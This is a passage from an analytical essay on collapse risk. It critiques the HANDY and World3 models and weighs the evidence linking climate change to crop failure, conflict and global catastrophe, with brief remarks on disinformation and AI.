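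Everything extracted goes into the store of wealth. A commoner normally consumes a subsistence wage s, and an elite member consumes κ times as much. Both amounts are multiplied by a factor f, which is 1 when the store is full enough and falls towards zero as it empties. With the published values, rationing starts when less than ten years' consumption is left, and the commoners' death rate then rises from 1% a year towards 7%. Elites starve only when f falls below 1/κ. If κ is 100, that happens when the store drops below 1% of the rationing threshold.

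Motesharrei and colleagues set λ at 100, γ at 0.01, s at 0.0005 and both birth rates at 3% a year. They begin most runs with 100 commoners and an empty store. If there are no elites, the largest population that nature can support indefinitely is

(γ/δ)(λ − ηs/δ),

where η is the share of the subsistence wage at which deaths equal births, here two-thirds. This reaches its maximum of 75,000 people when δ = 6.67 × 10⁻⁶. In the published runs, Motesharrei and colleagues increase δ from that optimum:

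| Extraction per worker | Population nature can support | Published outcome without elites |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 75,000 | Smooth approach to the limit |
| 2.5 times optimum | 48,000 | Overshoot, then shrinking swings |
| 4 times optimum | 32,800 | Repeated collapse and recovery |
| 5.5 times optimum | 24,800 | Collapse without recovery |

In the last run, a worker surrounded by untouched nature extracts more than seven times what they consume. The surplus accumulates and the population grows by 2% a year. Once there are more than about 27,300 workers (γλ/δ), they extract more than nature can regrow at any level of N, so N falls towards zero. The population keeps growing because people can still live on stored wealth. When the store runs low, deaths climb towards 7% a year while births stay at 3%. The population then shrinks by nearly 4% a year, which would halve it about every 17 years.

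The inequality run keeps extraction at the optimum but sets κ at 100 and adds an initial elite of 0.001 people. For around 500 years it looks almost identical to the stable run. But the elite grows by 2% a year, and by about year 660 it has roughly 500 members, who at their full rate of consumption would use up everything nature can regrow in a year. Commoners starve, and production falls for lack of workers. The elite dies later, and nature recovers.

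### How much of HANDY's result is built in

The overuse runs show how a store of wealth can hide a problem until it is too late to fix smoothly. They give weaker support for the claim that collapse can be irreversible. Both terms in the equation for nature are multiplied by N, the remaining stock, so in an exact solution nature can approach zero but never reach it, and it grows back after nearly all the workers have died. But Motesharrei and colleagues calculated their runs in one-year steps, and in a single step a large workforce can take more than the whole stock. The permanence of the collapse therefore comes from the one-year steps. A real fishery might well never recover from a few remaining fish, but the equations would need an extra term to represent that.

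The inequality result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Elites never die faster than commoners and die more slowly whenever food is short. If the birth rates are equal and nobody moves between classes, the elite's share of the population can never fall, and it rises in every famine. A stable mixture of both classes requires

(α_M − β_E)/κ = α_M − β_C,

where α_M is the 7% famine death rate. With equal birth rates, this holds only when κ = 1, which means no inequality.

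Motesharrei and colleagues model a stable unequal society with the inequality factor κ set to 10, but they lower the elite birth rate to 2% and raise the commoners' to 6.5% to achieve it. Deaths must match births to keep the population stable, so commoners survive on one-twelfth of the subsistence wage and live about 15 years on average. This is a strange example of a successful society, and it fits poorly with their advice to limit population growth.

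HANDY cannot serve as independent evidence for Kemp's theory that inequality causes collapse, because the modellers built that mechanism into the model. This does not prove that inequality is harmless. Motesharrei and colleagues compare the inequality run to the Maya and the overuse run to Easter Island, but they do not estimate κ or δ for either society. They describe HANDY as a tool for thought experiments and say they want later versions to let inequality change and to include several regions.

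### World3 and its standard run

The Club of Rome, a group of scientists and economists concerned about global problems, commissioned a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1970. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results from a model called World3. The model covers 1900 to 2100 and, by Roman's count, has 16 variables that change over time and 80 fixed parameters.

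World3 has five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. Limited farmland, shrinking resources and accumulating pollution counteract this growth.

In these models, effects often arrive late, so growth can continue well after the conditions that supported it have worsened. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) lists default delays for the updated World3 model. Persistent pollution and better health services each take 20 years to have their effect, and society needs two years to perceive a food shortage.

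The standard run, or "business as usual", leaves the historical settings unchanged. As the richest deposits run out, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting resources, which leaves less for new factories, farming and services. Industrial output falls, then food production falls and the death rate rises. According to Resilience, industrial output in this run begins to decline in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

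The MIT team also ran the model with other assumptions. Doubling the resources postpones the decline, but pollution then causes the collapse. In the "comprehensive technology" run, cleaner industry and higher crop yields prevent a collapse, although the cost of the technology eventually causes some decline. Only the "stabilised world" run avoids decline. It combines the technology with smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output.

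### Comparing World3 with what happened

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared these four scenarios with data on ten variables, using a 2004 version of World3. She measured the gap between scenario and data in level at the latest data point, the gap in rate of change, and the typical error over the preceding decades. She counted differences of up to 20% as a match for levels and typical errors, and up to 50% for rates of change.

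The simulated levels matched the real ones well. Depending on the scenario, the simulated population was 5% to 11% below the real one, food per person was 10% to 15% too low, and industrial output per person was 1% to 19% too high. Pollution fitted worst, with the scenarios about 20% away from one of its two indicators and about 60% from the other.

The scenarios matched the data much less well on rates of change than on levels. In all four scenarios, food per person was falling while the real supply was still rising. In the standard run, human welfare had also started to fall while the United Nations index was still rising. These mismatches matter more than the close match in levels, because a collapse scenario becomes distinctive only when its variables change direction.

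Herrington then counted how often each scenario was the closest match, allowing ties. Comprehensive technology was closest seven times, double resources six, the standard run four and the stabilised world three. Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, using the 1972 version, had found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington concluded that growth would probably stop within a decade or so, but that the data couldn't show whether a collapse would follow.

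They couldn't because the scenarios are nearly identical before about 2020. Doubling a resource stock makes little difference until the smaller stock has become expensive to extract. In the version Herrington used, the social policies of the stabilised world start only in 2002, and the model's delays then postpone their effects. Bayes' rule expresses the problem exactly. For two scenarios A and B,

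odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If a collapse scenario and a gentler decline scenario both predicted the same data, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data do not change the odds between them. Decades of agreement with the data can support what the scenarios share, mostly growth, without favouring collapse over a gentler decline.

### Refitting the model

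Nebel and colleagues went further and adjusted the model itself. They selected 35 parameters and had a computer vary them one at a time, keeping the changes that brought the model closer to about fifty years of data on eight variables. The weighted total error fell by 18%, but not every variable improved:

| Variable | Error in standard run | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
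| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |

The errors are comparable within a row but not between rows, because Nebel and colleagues used growth rates where the model and the data had different units.

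The refitted run still ends in collapse from resource depletion, with growth turning to decline between 2024 and 2030. Compared with the run before refitting, food peaks a little later and higher, and pollution peaks about fifty years later. All the alternative fits showed the same general pattern, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular fit.

Some of the new values are hard to believe, though. The pollution delay rises from 20 years to well over a century, and the share of the potential workforce that works rises from 75% to an impossible 102%. A fitting procedure will produce such values if they reduce the total error, whether or not they are realistic.

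The two studies also differ on the likely cause. In Herrington's counts, the double resources scenario fits better than the standard run, which suggests pollution, whereas Nebel and colleagues find the standard run slightly closer, which suggests resource scarcity. Nebel and colleagues admit that the data on resources and pollution are the least accurate. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) had already warned in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that World3's measures of both are hard to check against available data.

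Nebel and colleagues point to recent falls in human welfare and education as possible signs of the turning point. The falls began in 2019 and 2021, so the COVID-19 pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation, and they acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term events. They also say that its equations are valid only up to the peak, because people would reorganise the economy during a collapse. The steep decline shown in World3's famous graphs is therefore their least supported part.

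### Substitution, hidden structure and averages

Economists have criticised World3 since it appeared, mainly for leaving out prices. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less, recycle more or switch to aluminium. The American economist Robert Solow thought that a model without this response would exaggerate scarcity.

Herrington replies that even the scenario with very rapid technological progress, about 4% a year, ends in some decline. She adds that taxes still don't reflect the cost of pollution and depletion. This second point is stronger for pollution than for minerals. Emitters don't have to pay more as carbon dioxide accumulates unless a government makes them, but copper becomes more expensive as it becomes scarcer, even without a tax. Jørgen Randers, one of the original modellers, later accepted that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard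 run assumed, and he now expects pollution to halt growth. That makes collapse from resource exhaustion alone less persuasive than collapse from pollution.

A more general difficulty is that very different models can fit the same past. *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change* (2020) tracks world population, carbon dioxide, the share of energy from fossil fuels and, as a measure of human knowledge, the number of books in the Library of Congress. Its calibration leaves free how fast knowledge disappears and how strongly warming affects population. For each choice of these two parameters, the modellers fit the others to the historical record. A forecaster would want to know the two free parameters, but if warming has had little effect on world population so far, past population figures can't be used to estimate how many people further warming would kill.

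Adding detail to a model does not necessarily improve it. Some models simulate individual households, such as those of a valley in prehistoric Arizona. Roman warns that such models have so many adjustable parts that they risk becoming "a very sophisticated curve-fitting exercise". Smaller models are easier to understand but leave more out.

Averages can also hide shortages. If the world produced 10% more food than it needed, but half the population got 140% of its needs and the other half 80%, World3 would show a surplus. Whether famine followed would depend on trade, aid and export bans, which World3 leaves out because it has no separate countries. HANDY includes war, riots and emigration in a single rise in the death rate, which makes war a consequence of hunger, although war can also cause hunger.

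Earth4All, a newer model built for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*, includes separate regions, inequality and social tension. Nebel and colleagues report that in its pessimistic scenario, well-being declines over time as climate damage and tension increase, without the sharp drops of the standard run. This difference shows how much the shape of the original curves depends on the choice of variables.

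### What the modellers claim

The World3 team has always said that critics misread the model's purpose, which was to show how a system with exponential growth, limits and delays tends to behave. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Limits to Growth*, the team called its figures predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". The claim that *The Limits to Growth* said resources would run out by 1990 is false. Herrington notes that the turning points in the published graphs all come after 2000.

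This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a missed date as a refutation. But if the curves only illustrate behaviour, supporters cannot treat a close match with the population of 2020 as confirmation of a collapse in 2030. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) partly blames the original presentation. It argues that the MIT team presented a model of ideas as something more scientific, and that they had to tune its sensitive parameters to get the published results.

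World3 is most convincing as a conditional argument. If growth is exponential, the limits can deteriorate and people respond late, overshoot is likely, and removing one limit may only expose another. The argument would fail if people responded quickly enough or could keep replacing what they used up. Judging whether those conditions hold requires evidence from history and economics, because they are assumptions in the simulation.

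### Disinformation and AI

HANDY and World3 have no variable for what people believe, so they cannot represent disinformation directly. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) adds ideology to HANDY, but a shared ideology is different from a false report. The nearest equivalent in World3 is the two-year delay before society recognises a food shortage. A modeller could assume that a campaign denying the shortage lengthens this delay. Longer delays tend to produce larger overshoots, so the effect might be serious, but someone would first have to measure how much time disinformation adds, if any.

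A more recent model, *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), focuses on the same physical limits as World3. It has no calibrated dates and leaves out inequality, trade, political conflict and the technological change that a society generates for itself. Its equations produce thresholds gradually, so modelling a war, a solar storm or an AI-assisted attack on power grids would require adding a random jump or a sudden change in the parameters.

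Modellers could represent some slower effects of AI by changing existing settings, for example to speed up technological progress or resource extraction. Gradual disempowerment is harder to add, because a graph from HANDY or World3 could show a healthy society while people lost control over its decisions.

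## Climate change: impact models and causal chains

World3 combines all persistent pollution into one variable. Climate researchers can work in more detail because they can measure many of the steps between burning coal and losing a harvest. In the proposed route to collapse, emissions warm the planet, causing crop losses and dangerous heat. These would raise food prices and displace people, leading to conflict and state failure, and local failures would then spread across most of the world. The early steps have the best evidence, and researchers who disagree about catastrophe mostly disagree about the later ones.

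### Emissions and warming

The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C since pre-industrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), citing the latest Emissions Gap Report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reports that this estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have begun to fall.

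UNEP published its projections in October 2026. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, published its own in November, and LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* summarises them. The two sets are close:

| Assumption | Warming by 2100, UNEP | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Governments keep current policies | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
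| They also meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| They also reach all their net-zero targets | 2.1 °C | 1.9 °C |

UNEP gives its 2.6 °C figure a 66% probability, as OKO.press' *ONZ* notes. By this UNEP means a 66% chance of staying at or below that temperature, so there is a one-in-three chance of exceeding it. The bottom row depends on promises that current policies do not yet match. Staying below 1.5 °C is no longer realistic, because total emissions from 2026 onwards would have to remain under 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Health Policy Watch. At the current rate, the world will emit that much in a little over three years.

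Even if researchers knew future emissions exactly, they could not say exactly how much warming would follow. They express this uncertainty through equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually results from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. For a sensitivity S, the warming from carbon dioxide alone is roughly

ΔT = S × log₂(C/280),

where C is the concentration in parts per million and 280 is about the pre-industrial level. If C settled at 600, a sensitivity of 3 °C would give 3.3 °C of warming and a sensitivity of 4.5 °C would give 4.9 °C. Oceans warm slowly, so much of that difference would appear only after 2100.

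The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, puts climate sensitivity at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues add that it has an 18% probability of exceeding 4.5 °C. They describe the distribution as heavy-tailed, meaning very high values are more probable than very low ones.

High values are possible, but an 18% chance of climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C looks too high. The likely range nominally leaves about a sixth of the probability above 4 °C, so less than a sixth can lie above 4.5 °C. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues, whose assessment the IPCC relied on heavily, gave 4.7 °C as the 95th percentile in their main calculation, which implies a somewhat more than 5% chance of values above 4.5 °C. That risk is still worth planning for, since it exists even if governments follow a moderate emissions path.

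### Tipping points

The formula for warming assumes that the climate responds smoothly, so it leaves out tipping points. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, often irreversibly. In modelling that Kemp and colleagues cite, the West Antarctic ice sheet starts losing ice irreversibly at about 2 °C of warming, and it would not regain its present shape even if temperatures returned to today's level. Crossing one tipping point can also bring another closer, which researchers call a tipping cascade.

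Tropical coral may be the first system to have tipped. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by Tim Lenton, concluded that warm-water reefs had already passed their threshold, which has a central estimate of 1.2 °C of warming. Observers had recorded bleaching on most of the world's reef area since 2023. Some reef scientists consider the conclusion premature, because corals may adapt and some reefs could survive 2 °C.

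The evidence is less settled for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water towards northern Europe. In October 2024, 44 climate scientists warned Nordic governments that earlier assessments had greatly underestimated the risk of its collapse. Two studies followed in 2025. Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that the circulation weakened but continued in 34 climate models, even under extreme greenhouse gas levels. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues studied the smaller number of simulations that run well past 2100, and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions and 37% of those with intermediate emissions. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a weak remnant can survive what Drijfhout and colleagues call a shutdown. A shutdown would cool northern Europe and shift tropical rains, which could damage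 harvests on several continents within decades.

Ice sheets melt over centuries, which gives people time to move or build defences. Their melting is therefore less likely to cause a rapid collapse of civilisation, although it could leave later generations with far less coastal land.

Warming can also release more greenhouse gas from thawing permafrost, wetlands and wildfires. Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* mentions a September 2026 study of these emissions that called for governments to monitor and count them. Kemp and colleagues note that models often omit such feedbacks. They also cite simulations in which low-lying clouds break up at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding about 8 °C of warming. That concentration is nearly three times today's level, and current policies do not lead to it this century.

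### Heat and harvests

Farm records provide direct evidence that weather damages crops. *Increased probability of hot and dry weather extremes during the growing season* compares weather data with reported yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat from 1980 to 2009. Years that were both very hot and very dry reduced the yields of all four crops. These conditions also became more common, and their probability rose up to sixfold in wheat areas.

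Estimates of how much year-to-year variation in crop yields comes from the weather depend on the method. For US maize, *Predicting spatial and temporal variability in crop yields* gives 42% from models that simulate plant growth, 51% from a linear regression and 93% from machine learning. The highest figure may mean that the older methods missed important effects, but a flexible model can also fit coincidental patterns in the data. The spread is therefore a reason not to rely on any single projection.

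Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated in 2025, using records from 54 countries, that each additional degree of global warming reduces food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption, after allowing for some adaptation by farmers. At that rate, warming from today's 1.4 °C to 2.8 °C would reduce production by about 6% of recommended consumption, which is serious for poor households but far from a general famine.

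*The impact of 1.5 °C and 2.0 °C global warming* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2022) combines climate, crop and trade models. It projects that world maize yields would rise by 0.18% at 1.5 °C of warming but fall by 10.8% at 2 °C. Wheat yields may rise in some regions, because extra carbon dioxide helps wheat grow and cold areas become warmer.

An average loss is easier to manage than several bad harvests at once. A 2018 study by Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters, the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine, would all lose more than 10% of their production in the same year. These countries supplied 87% of world maize exports. The annual chance is almost zero in today's climate, but rises to 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues repeat these percentages but misdescribe them as the chance of production losses above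 10% in the top four maize-producing regions, which they state grow 87% of the world's maize.

The correction matters because most countries use the maize they grow for their own food and animal feed, and only about 15% of the world's crop is exported. Importers would suffer first and could lose more than 10% of their supply. Suppose an exporter harvests 100 tonnes, uses 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 10 tonnes and it still keeps 70 for its own consumers, its exports fall by a third.

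An event with an annual chance of 86% is also more like a permanently poorer harvest than a rare shock. If yields averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 8 (invented figures), they would fall below 90 in about one year in nine. If warming lowered the average to 80 without making the weather more variable, they would fall below 90 in about eight years in nine. Tigchelaar and colleagues found that warming both lowered average yields and made them more variable. They assumed that breeders would not develop more heat-tolerant maize, so 86% is not a forecast for a world in which farmers have decades to change their seeds or crops.

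A newer estimate concerns drought instead of yields. Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026), in *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, used climate models to calculate how often drought might strike a record-shattering share of the world's maize area. With intermediate emissions, the chance of at least one such event between 2026 and 2099 is 52% (32% to 80% across individual models), equivalent to a constant risk of about 1% a year. The worst global droughts arise when several regions have moderately bad years together, so they can happen without an unprecedented drought in any one country.

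*Larger-scale ocean-atmospheric patterns drive synergistic variability and world-wide volatility of wheat yields* links simultaneous wheat losses to warmer oceans and finds that they were more frequent in the last two decades of its data. For maize, the annual probability that all the main growing regions face climate risks together rose only slightly, from 0.8% to 1.1% between 1961 and 2016, according to *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*.

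### People in extreme heat

Heat can also kill people directly. Kemp and colleagues project that by about 2070 around 2 billion people will live where the mean annual temperature is above 29 °C. Today about 30 million people live in places that hot, which cover 0.8% of the world's land, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

The projection combines fairly high emissions with rapid population growth and assumes that people do not move away. Critics consider the emissions implausible, but current policies would produce the same 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. In 2023, Lenton, Chi Xu and colleagues addressed this criticism with an estimate for 2.7 °C of warming and a world population of 9.5 billion. They again found about 2 billion people above 29 °C, so the figure does not depend solely on the original scenario. At 1.5 °C of warming, they found about a fifth as many.

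The 29 °C estimate counts exposure but leaves out vulnerability, and 29 °C is not a limit to human survival. Khartoum and Mecca are already about that hot. Kemp and colleagues also cite the IPCC's warning that 50% to 75% of humanity could experience life-threatening heat and humidity by 2100, which again concerns exposure.

Estimates of deaths are much smaller. In 2021 Daniel Bressler estimated that higher temperatures would cause 83 million additional deaths by 2100 if warming reached 4.1 °C, not counting deaths from famine, war and disease. This would be an enormous loss of life, but it is about 1% of the present population, spread over eighty years, and far below the thresholds for a global catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues cite a review that found only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed more extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. There is very little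 evidence in either direction about deaths from these causes, which would matter most to an argument about collapse.

### Food prices and displacement

A poor harvest affects people elsewhere mainly through prices. Economists measure how strongly buyers and farmers respond to a price change with elasticities, and a simple approximation is

percentage rise in price ≈ percentage shortfall / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

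where both elasticities are positive numbers. They are small for staple food, because people have to eat and farmers cannot quickly plant much more. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that diverting about 5% of the calories in the world's main staple crops to American ethanol would raise food prices by about 30%. The two elasticities therefore add up to roughly one-sixth.

By that rule, the smallest event Tigchelaar and colleagues counted would raise staple prices by about 12%. The four exporters grow roughly half the world's maize, and maize supplies about 40% of the calories in the main staples, so a 10% loss removes about 2% of those calories. The price of maize itself would rise more. Importing countries would struggle, but the world has been through worse without a general breakdown. In 2012 drought cut the US maize harvest by 13% from the previous year and pushed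 prices to a record.

Government responses can turn a moderate shortage into a severe one. In 2010 a heatwave destroyed about a third of Russia's grain harvest and the government banned wheat exports. World wheat prices more than doubled between the middle of that year and early 2011. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* attributes part of the 2008 food crisis to harvest losses and notes that storage and trade normally compensate for local failures. They may not when stocks are low and exporting countries stop selling abroad. Nobody has observed severe harvest failures in several major growing regions at once, so researchers have to use models to estimate the size of that shock.

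Researchers can count people who flee a storm or flood. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre recorded 45.8 million such movements within countries in 2024, many of them short evacuations. The effects of slower changes are harder to isolate, since a farmer who leaves dry land may also want a city job. In 2021 the World Bank projected that 44 million to 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050, depending mainly on emissions and development. Migration can also be a successful adaptation, and people too poor to leave may be in greater danger than those who can.

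### Climate and armed conflict

The best-known estimate of climate's effect on violence comes from Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel, who reanalysed 60 studies in 2013. They compared each place with itself over time, so permanent differences in wealth or geography could not explain the results. For each shift of one standard deviation towards warmer or more extreme conditions, the median estimate was a 4% rise in violence between individuals and a 14% rise in conflict between groups.

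These are relative increases. If a country has a 2% chance of civil conflict each year, a 14% rise takes it to about 2.3%. Hsiang and colleagues expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Compounding the 14% rise for each standard deviation would raise the annual risk to between 2.6% and 3.4%, which could mean many more wars worldwide, although most countries would still be at peace in any given year. This extrapolation assumes that people respond to gradual warming as they do to one hot year, but they may adapt, or the harm may accumulate.

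Halvard Buhaug and 25 colleagues objected in 2014 to how such analyses had selected studies and combined different kinds of violence. When they corrected some of these problems, the results were mixed and inconclusive. Courtland Adams and colleagues added in 2018 that researchers tend to study countries that already have conflicts, which makes it harder to learn why other places with similar droughts remain peaceful.

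In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues brought together 11 experts who had taken different sides in the debate over climate and conflict. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. All considered poverty, weak government and a recent history of violence more important. On average they put the chance that climate would substantially increase conflict risk at 13% in a world 2 °C warmer and 26% at 4 °C. The agreement is useful, but the future figures are judgements because there are no data from a 4 °C world.

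Syria shows how hard it is to establish the cause of even a single war. Some researchers link its civil war to a drought that they say warming made more likely. But in 2017, Jan Selby and colleagues found no clear evidence that human-caused warming contributed to the drought. They also thought that far fewer people had migrated because of the drought than others claimed, and found no solid evidence that those migrants helped start the war. Even if the drought contributed to the war, the government's violent response to protesters was a much more immediate cause.

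Researchers have no comparable estimate of climate's effect on the next step, from conflict to state failure. Kemp and colleagues compare a map of projected heat in 2070 with an index of present-day state fragility and find that many of the hottest areas lie in already unstable countries. The overlap identifies where help might matter most, but it cannot show how many governments will fail, because states can become much stronger or weaker in half a century.

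### The case for a global catastrophe

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for taking a climate catastrophe seriously. The first is history, since climate change played some part in earlier collapses and in all five great mass extinctions. The Maya evidence shows how hard that part is to measure. Their more persuasive historical point is that large farming societies developed in the unusually stable climate of the past 12,000 years, and that population has been densest where the mean annual temperature is about 13 °C.

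Their second concern is that warming could directly cause another catastrophe, such as a war between major powers or a new epidemic. The third is that smaller stresses on food, land and the economy could accumulate until several systems fail together. The last is the latent danger that a hotter climate could prevent recovery from a different disaster.

Their causal loop diagram, "Cascading global climate failure", brings these concerns together, using solid and dotted lines in place of plus and minus signs. The possible cascades they discuss include conflict, disease, political change and economic crisis. Misinformation can weaken the response at several points, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

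Such a diagram can reveal a feedback that researchers would miss if they studied farming and war separately. But it doesn't show how strong each link is or how long each effect takes, and a loop with one weak link may die out. Kemp and colleagues call it a simplified picture and propose filling the gap with models that researchers can subject to standard disaster scenarios. They mention one effort that drew on 41 studies to map how climate change, food insecurity, deaths, conflict and emigration are related.

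Attempts to limit warming can also start a cascade. Injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but the particles fall out within a few years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If war or economic failure stopped the injections, the warming they had masked would return quickly, which Kemp and colleagues call "termination shock". Moderate warming that most countries could handle over a century might be unmanageable if it happened within a decade or two.

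### The dispute over worst cases

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but denied that researchers neglect it. They pointed out that the most extreme emissions scenarios, now widely considered implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. The maps in *Climate Endgame* use a scenario with slightly lower emissions, which assumes that the world still depends heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy.

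Burgess and colleagues proposed a more plausible high-end scenario, with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Economists' estimates of the damage from that much warming range from about 2% to 15% of world output. Burgess and colleagues expected income per person to more than double in most countries, even under pessimistic assumptions about growth. If income doubled and damage then reduced it by 15%, it would still be 70% higher than at the start.

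In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accepted that the highest emissions looked unlikely, but argued that strong feedbacks, or more decades of moderate emissions, could still produce the same temperatures. They also objected that counting mentions of a scenario does not measure research on catastrophe, because a study can use high emissions and examine only ordinary damage. Conversely, moderate warming could be catastrophic in a fragile society.

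The 2026 emissions projections support Burgess and colleagues, since current policies lead to 2.7 or 2.8 °C of warming, in the middle of the range they proposed. But that range extends past 3 °C, where Kemp and colleagues' definition of extreme climate change begins, so extreme warming in their sense remains possible without a return to coal. Steel and colleagues also warned against relying on forecasts of cheap renewable energy, noting that coal use reached a record in 2021 after many people had expected it to decline.

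The economic estimates can understate the danger. Farming produces about 4% of world output, so a calculation that values food at its normal price would count the loss of a quarter of all food as a loss of about 1%, even though other goods cannot replace food. Higher estimates have problems too. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Maximilian Kotz and colleagues projected a 19% loss of income by mid-century. They retracted the paper in December 2025 after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result.

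Kemp and colleagues also offered a calculation. They listed five layers at which things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, impacts, social fragility and human responses. If each has a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that failure in any one layer is enough. High emissions do not kill people unless the climate responds and the impacts are severe. If all five layers had to fail, independent 1% risks would give a chance of one in ten billion. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the layers are not independent, and strong connections between them could raise this chance to as much as 1%. If one failure were enough, the chance could not exceed 5%, however the layers were connected. The true structure is somewhere between these two cases,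 and nobody has measured any of the five probabilities. The calculation therefore shows why several small risks deserve attention, but it does not estimate the danger.

The two sides also disagreed about the effects of warning people. Burgess and colleagues noted that fears of overpopulation had encouraged forced sterilisation and abortion programmes, including under China's one-child policy. They also cited an international survey in which 45% of young people reported that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. Kemp and colleagues answered that research on nuclear winter had encouraged disarmament, not dictatorship, and that reassuring misinformation can also be dangerous. These examples show that fear can lead to very different policies, which is a reason to state probabilities carefully. They are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

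### From local failures to a global collapse

Steel and colleagues group the proposed mechanisms by which climate change could cause collapse into three types. Climate impacts could destroy food and water supplies directly, cause political conflict that prevents adaptation, or weaken societies until a war or pandemic causes their collapse. Past collapses rarely had climate as their only cause, so the two indirect mechanisms are more credible. They also leave more opportunities to interrupt the process. For example, many cities on sinking land have built sea walls and extended their coastlines instead of being abandoned.

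No observation covers the final step, and the quality of evidence falls steadily on the way to it:

| Link | Kind of evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions to warming | Measured, with physical models for the future | Strong on direction, with a wide range for the amount |
| Warming to crop losses and heat deaths | Measured at today's temperatures, modelled above them | Good now, much weaker near 4 °C |
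| Crop losses to food prices | Measured in past crises, modelled for simultaneous failures | Good for moderate shocks |
| Climate to displacement | Counted after storms and floods, modelled for gradual change | Mixed |
| Climate to armed conflict | Measured statistically, with disputed methods | Some effect is likely, but other causes matter more |
| Conflict to state failure | Case histories | Climate's share is mostly a judgement |
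| Local failures to global collapse | Scenarios and diagrams | Judgement |

On this evidence, warming of 2.5 to 3 °C would probably make local collapses more common, especially in hot, poor countries that import food and already have weak governments. A global collapse would require those failures to spread to countries with large harvests, functioning states and the money to adapt. That could happen through simultaneous crop failures and export bans, a major war or a rapid change in ocean circulation. Researchers cannot yet give a defensible probability for any of these, but that is not evidence that the probability is negligible.

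## Disinformation and other harms already observed

Climate researchers think misinformation can weaken the response to a heatwave or a failed harvest. Other researchers think it could itself lead to collapse. They argue that false or manipulated information lowers trust in governments, scientists and the press. A population that trusts none of them cannot agree on what is happening or whom to follow, so it responds late or badly to a pandemic, a war or a climate shock. Most of the deaths would come from the mishandled crisis rather than directly from the false information.

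Researchers studying disinformation have measured what people see and believe far more often than how people behave, and have hardly measured its effect on institutions.

### The case for epistemic security

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, define "epistemic security" as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. They developed the idea in workshops where participants worked through invented crises. They argue that publishers sacrifice accuracy for attention, insular communities reject whatever challenges their views, and new technology makes it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* gives the example of COVID-19, when false claims about cures and face coverings made it harder to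 unite the public in response.

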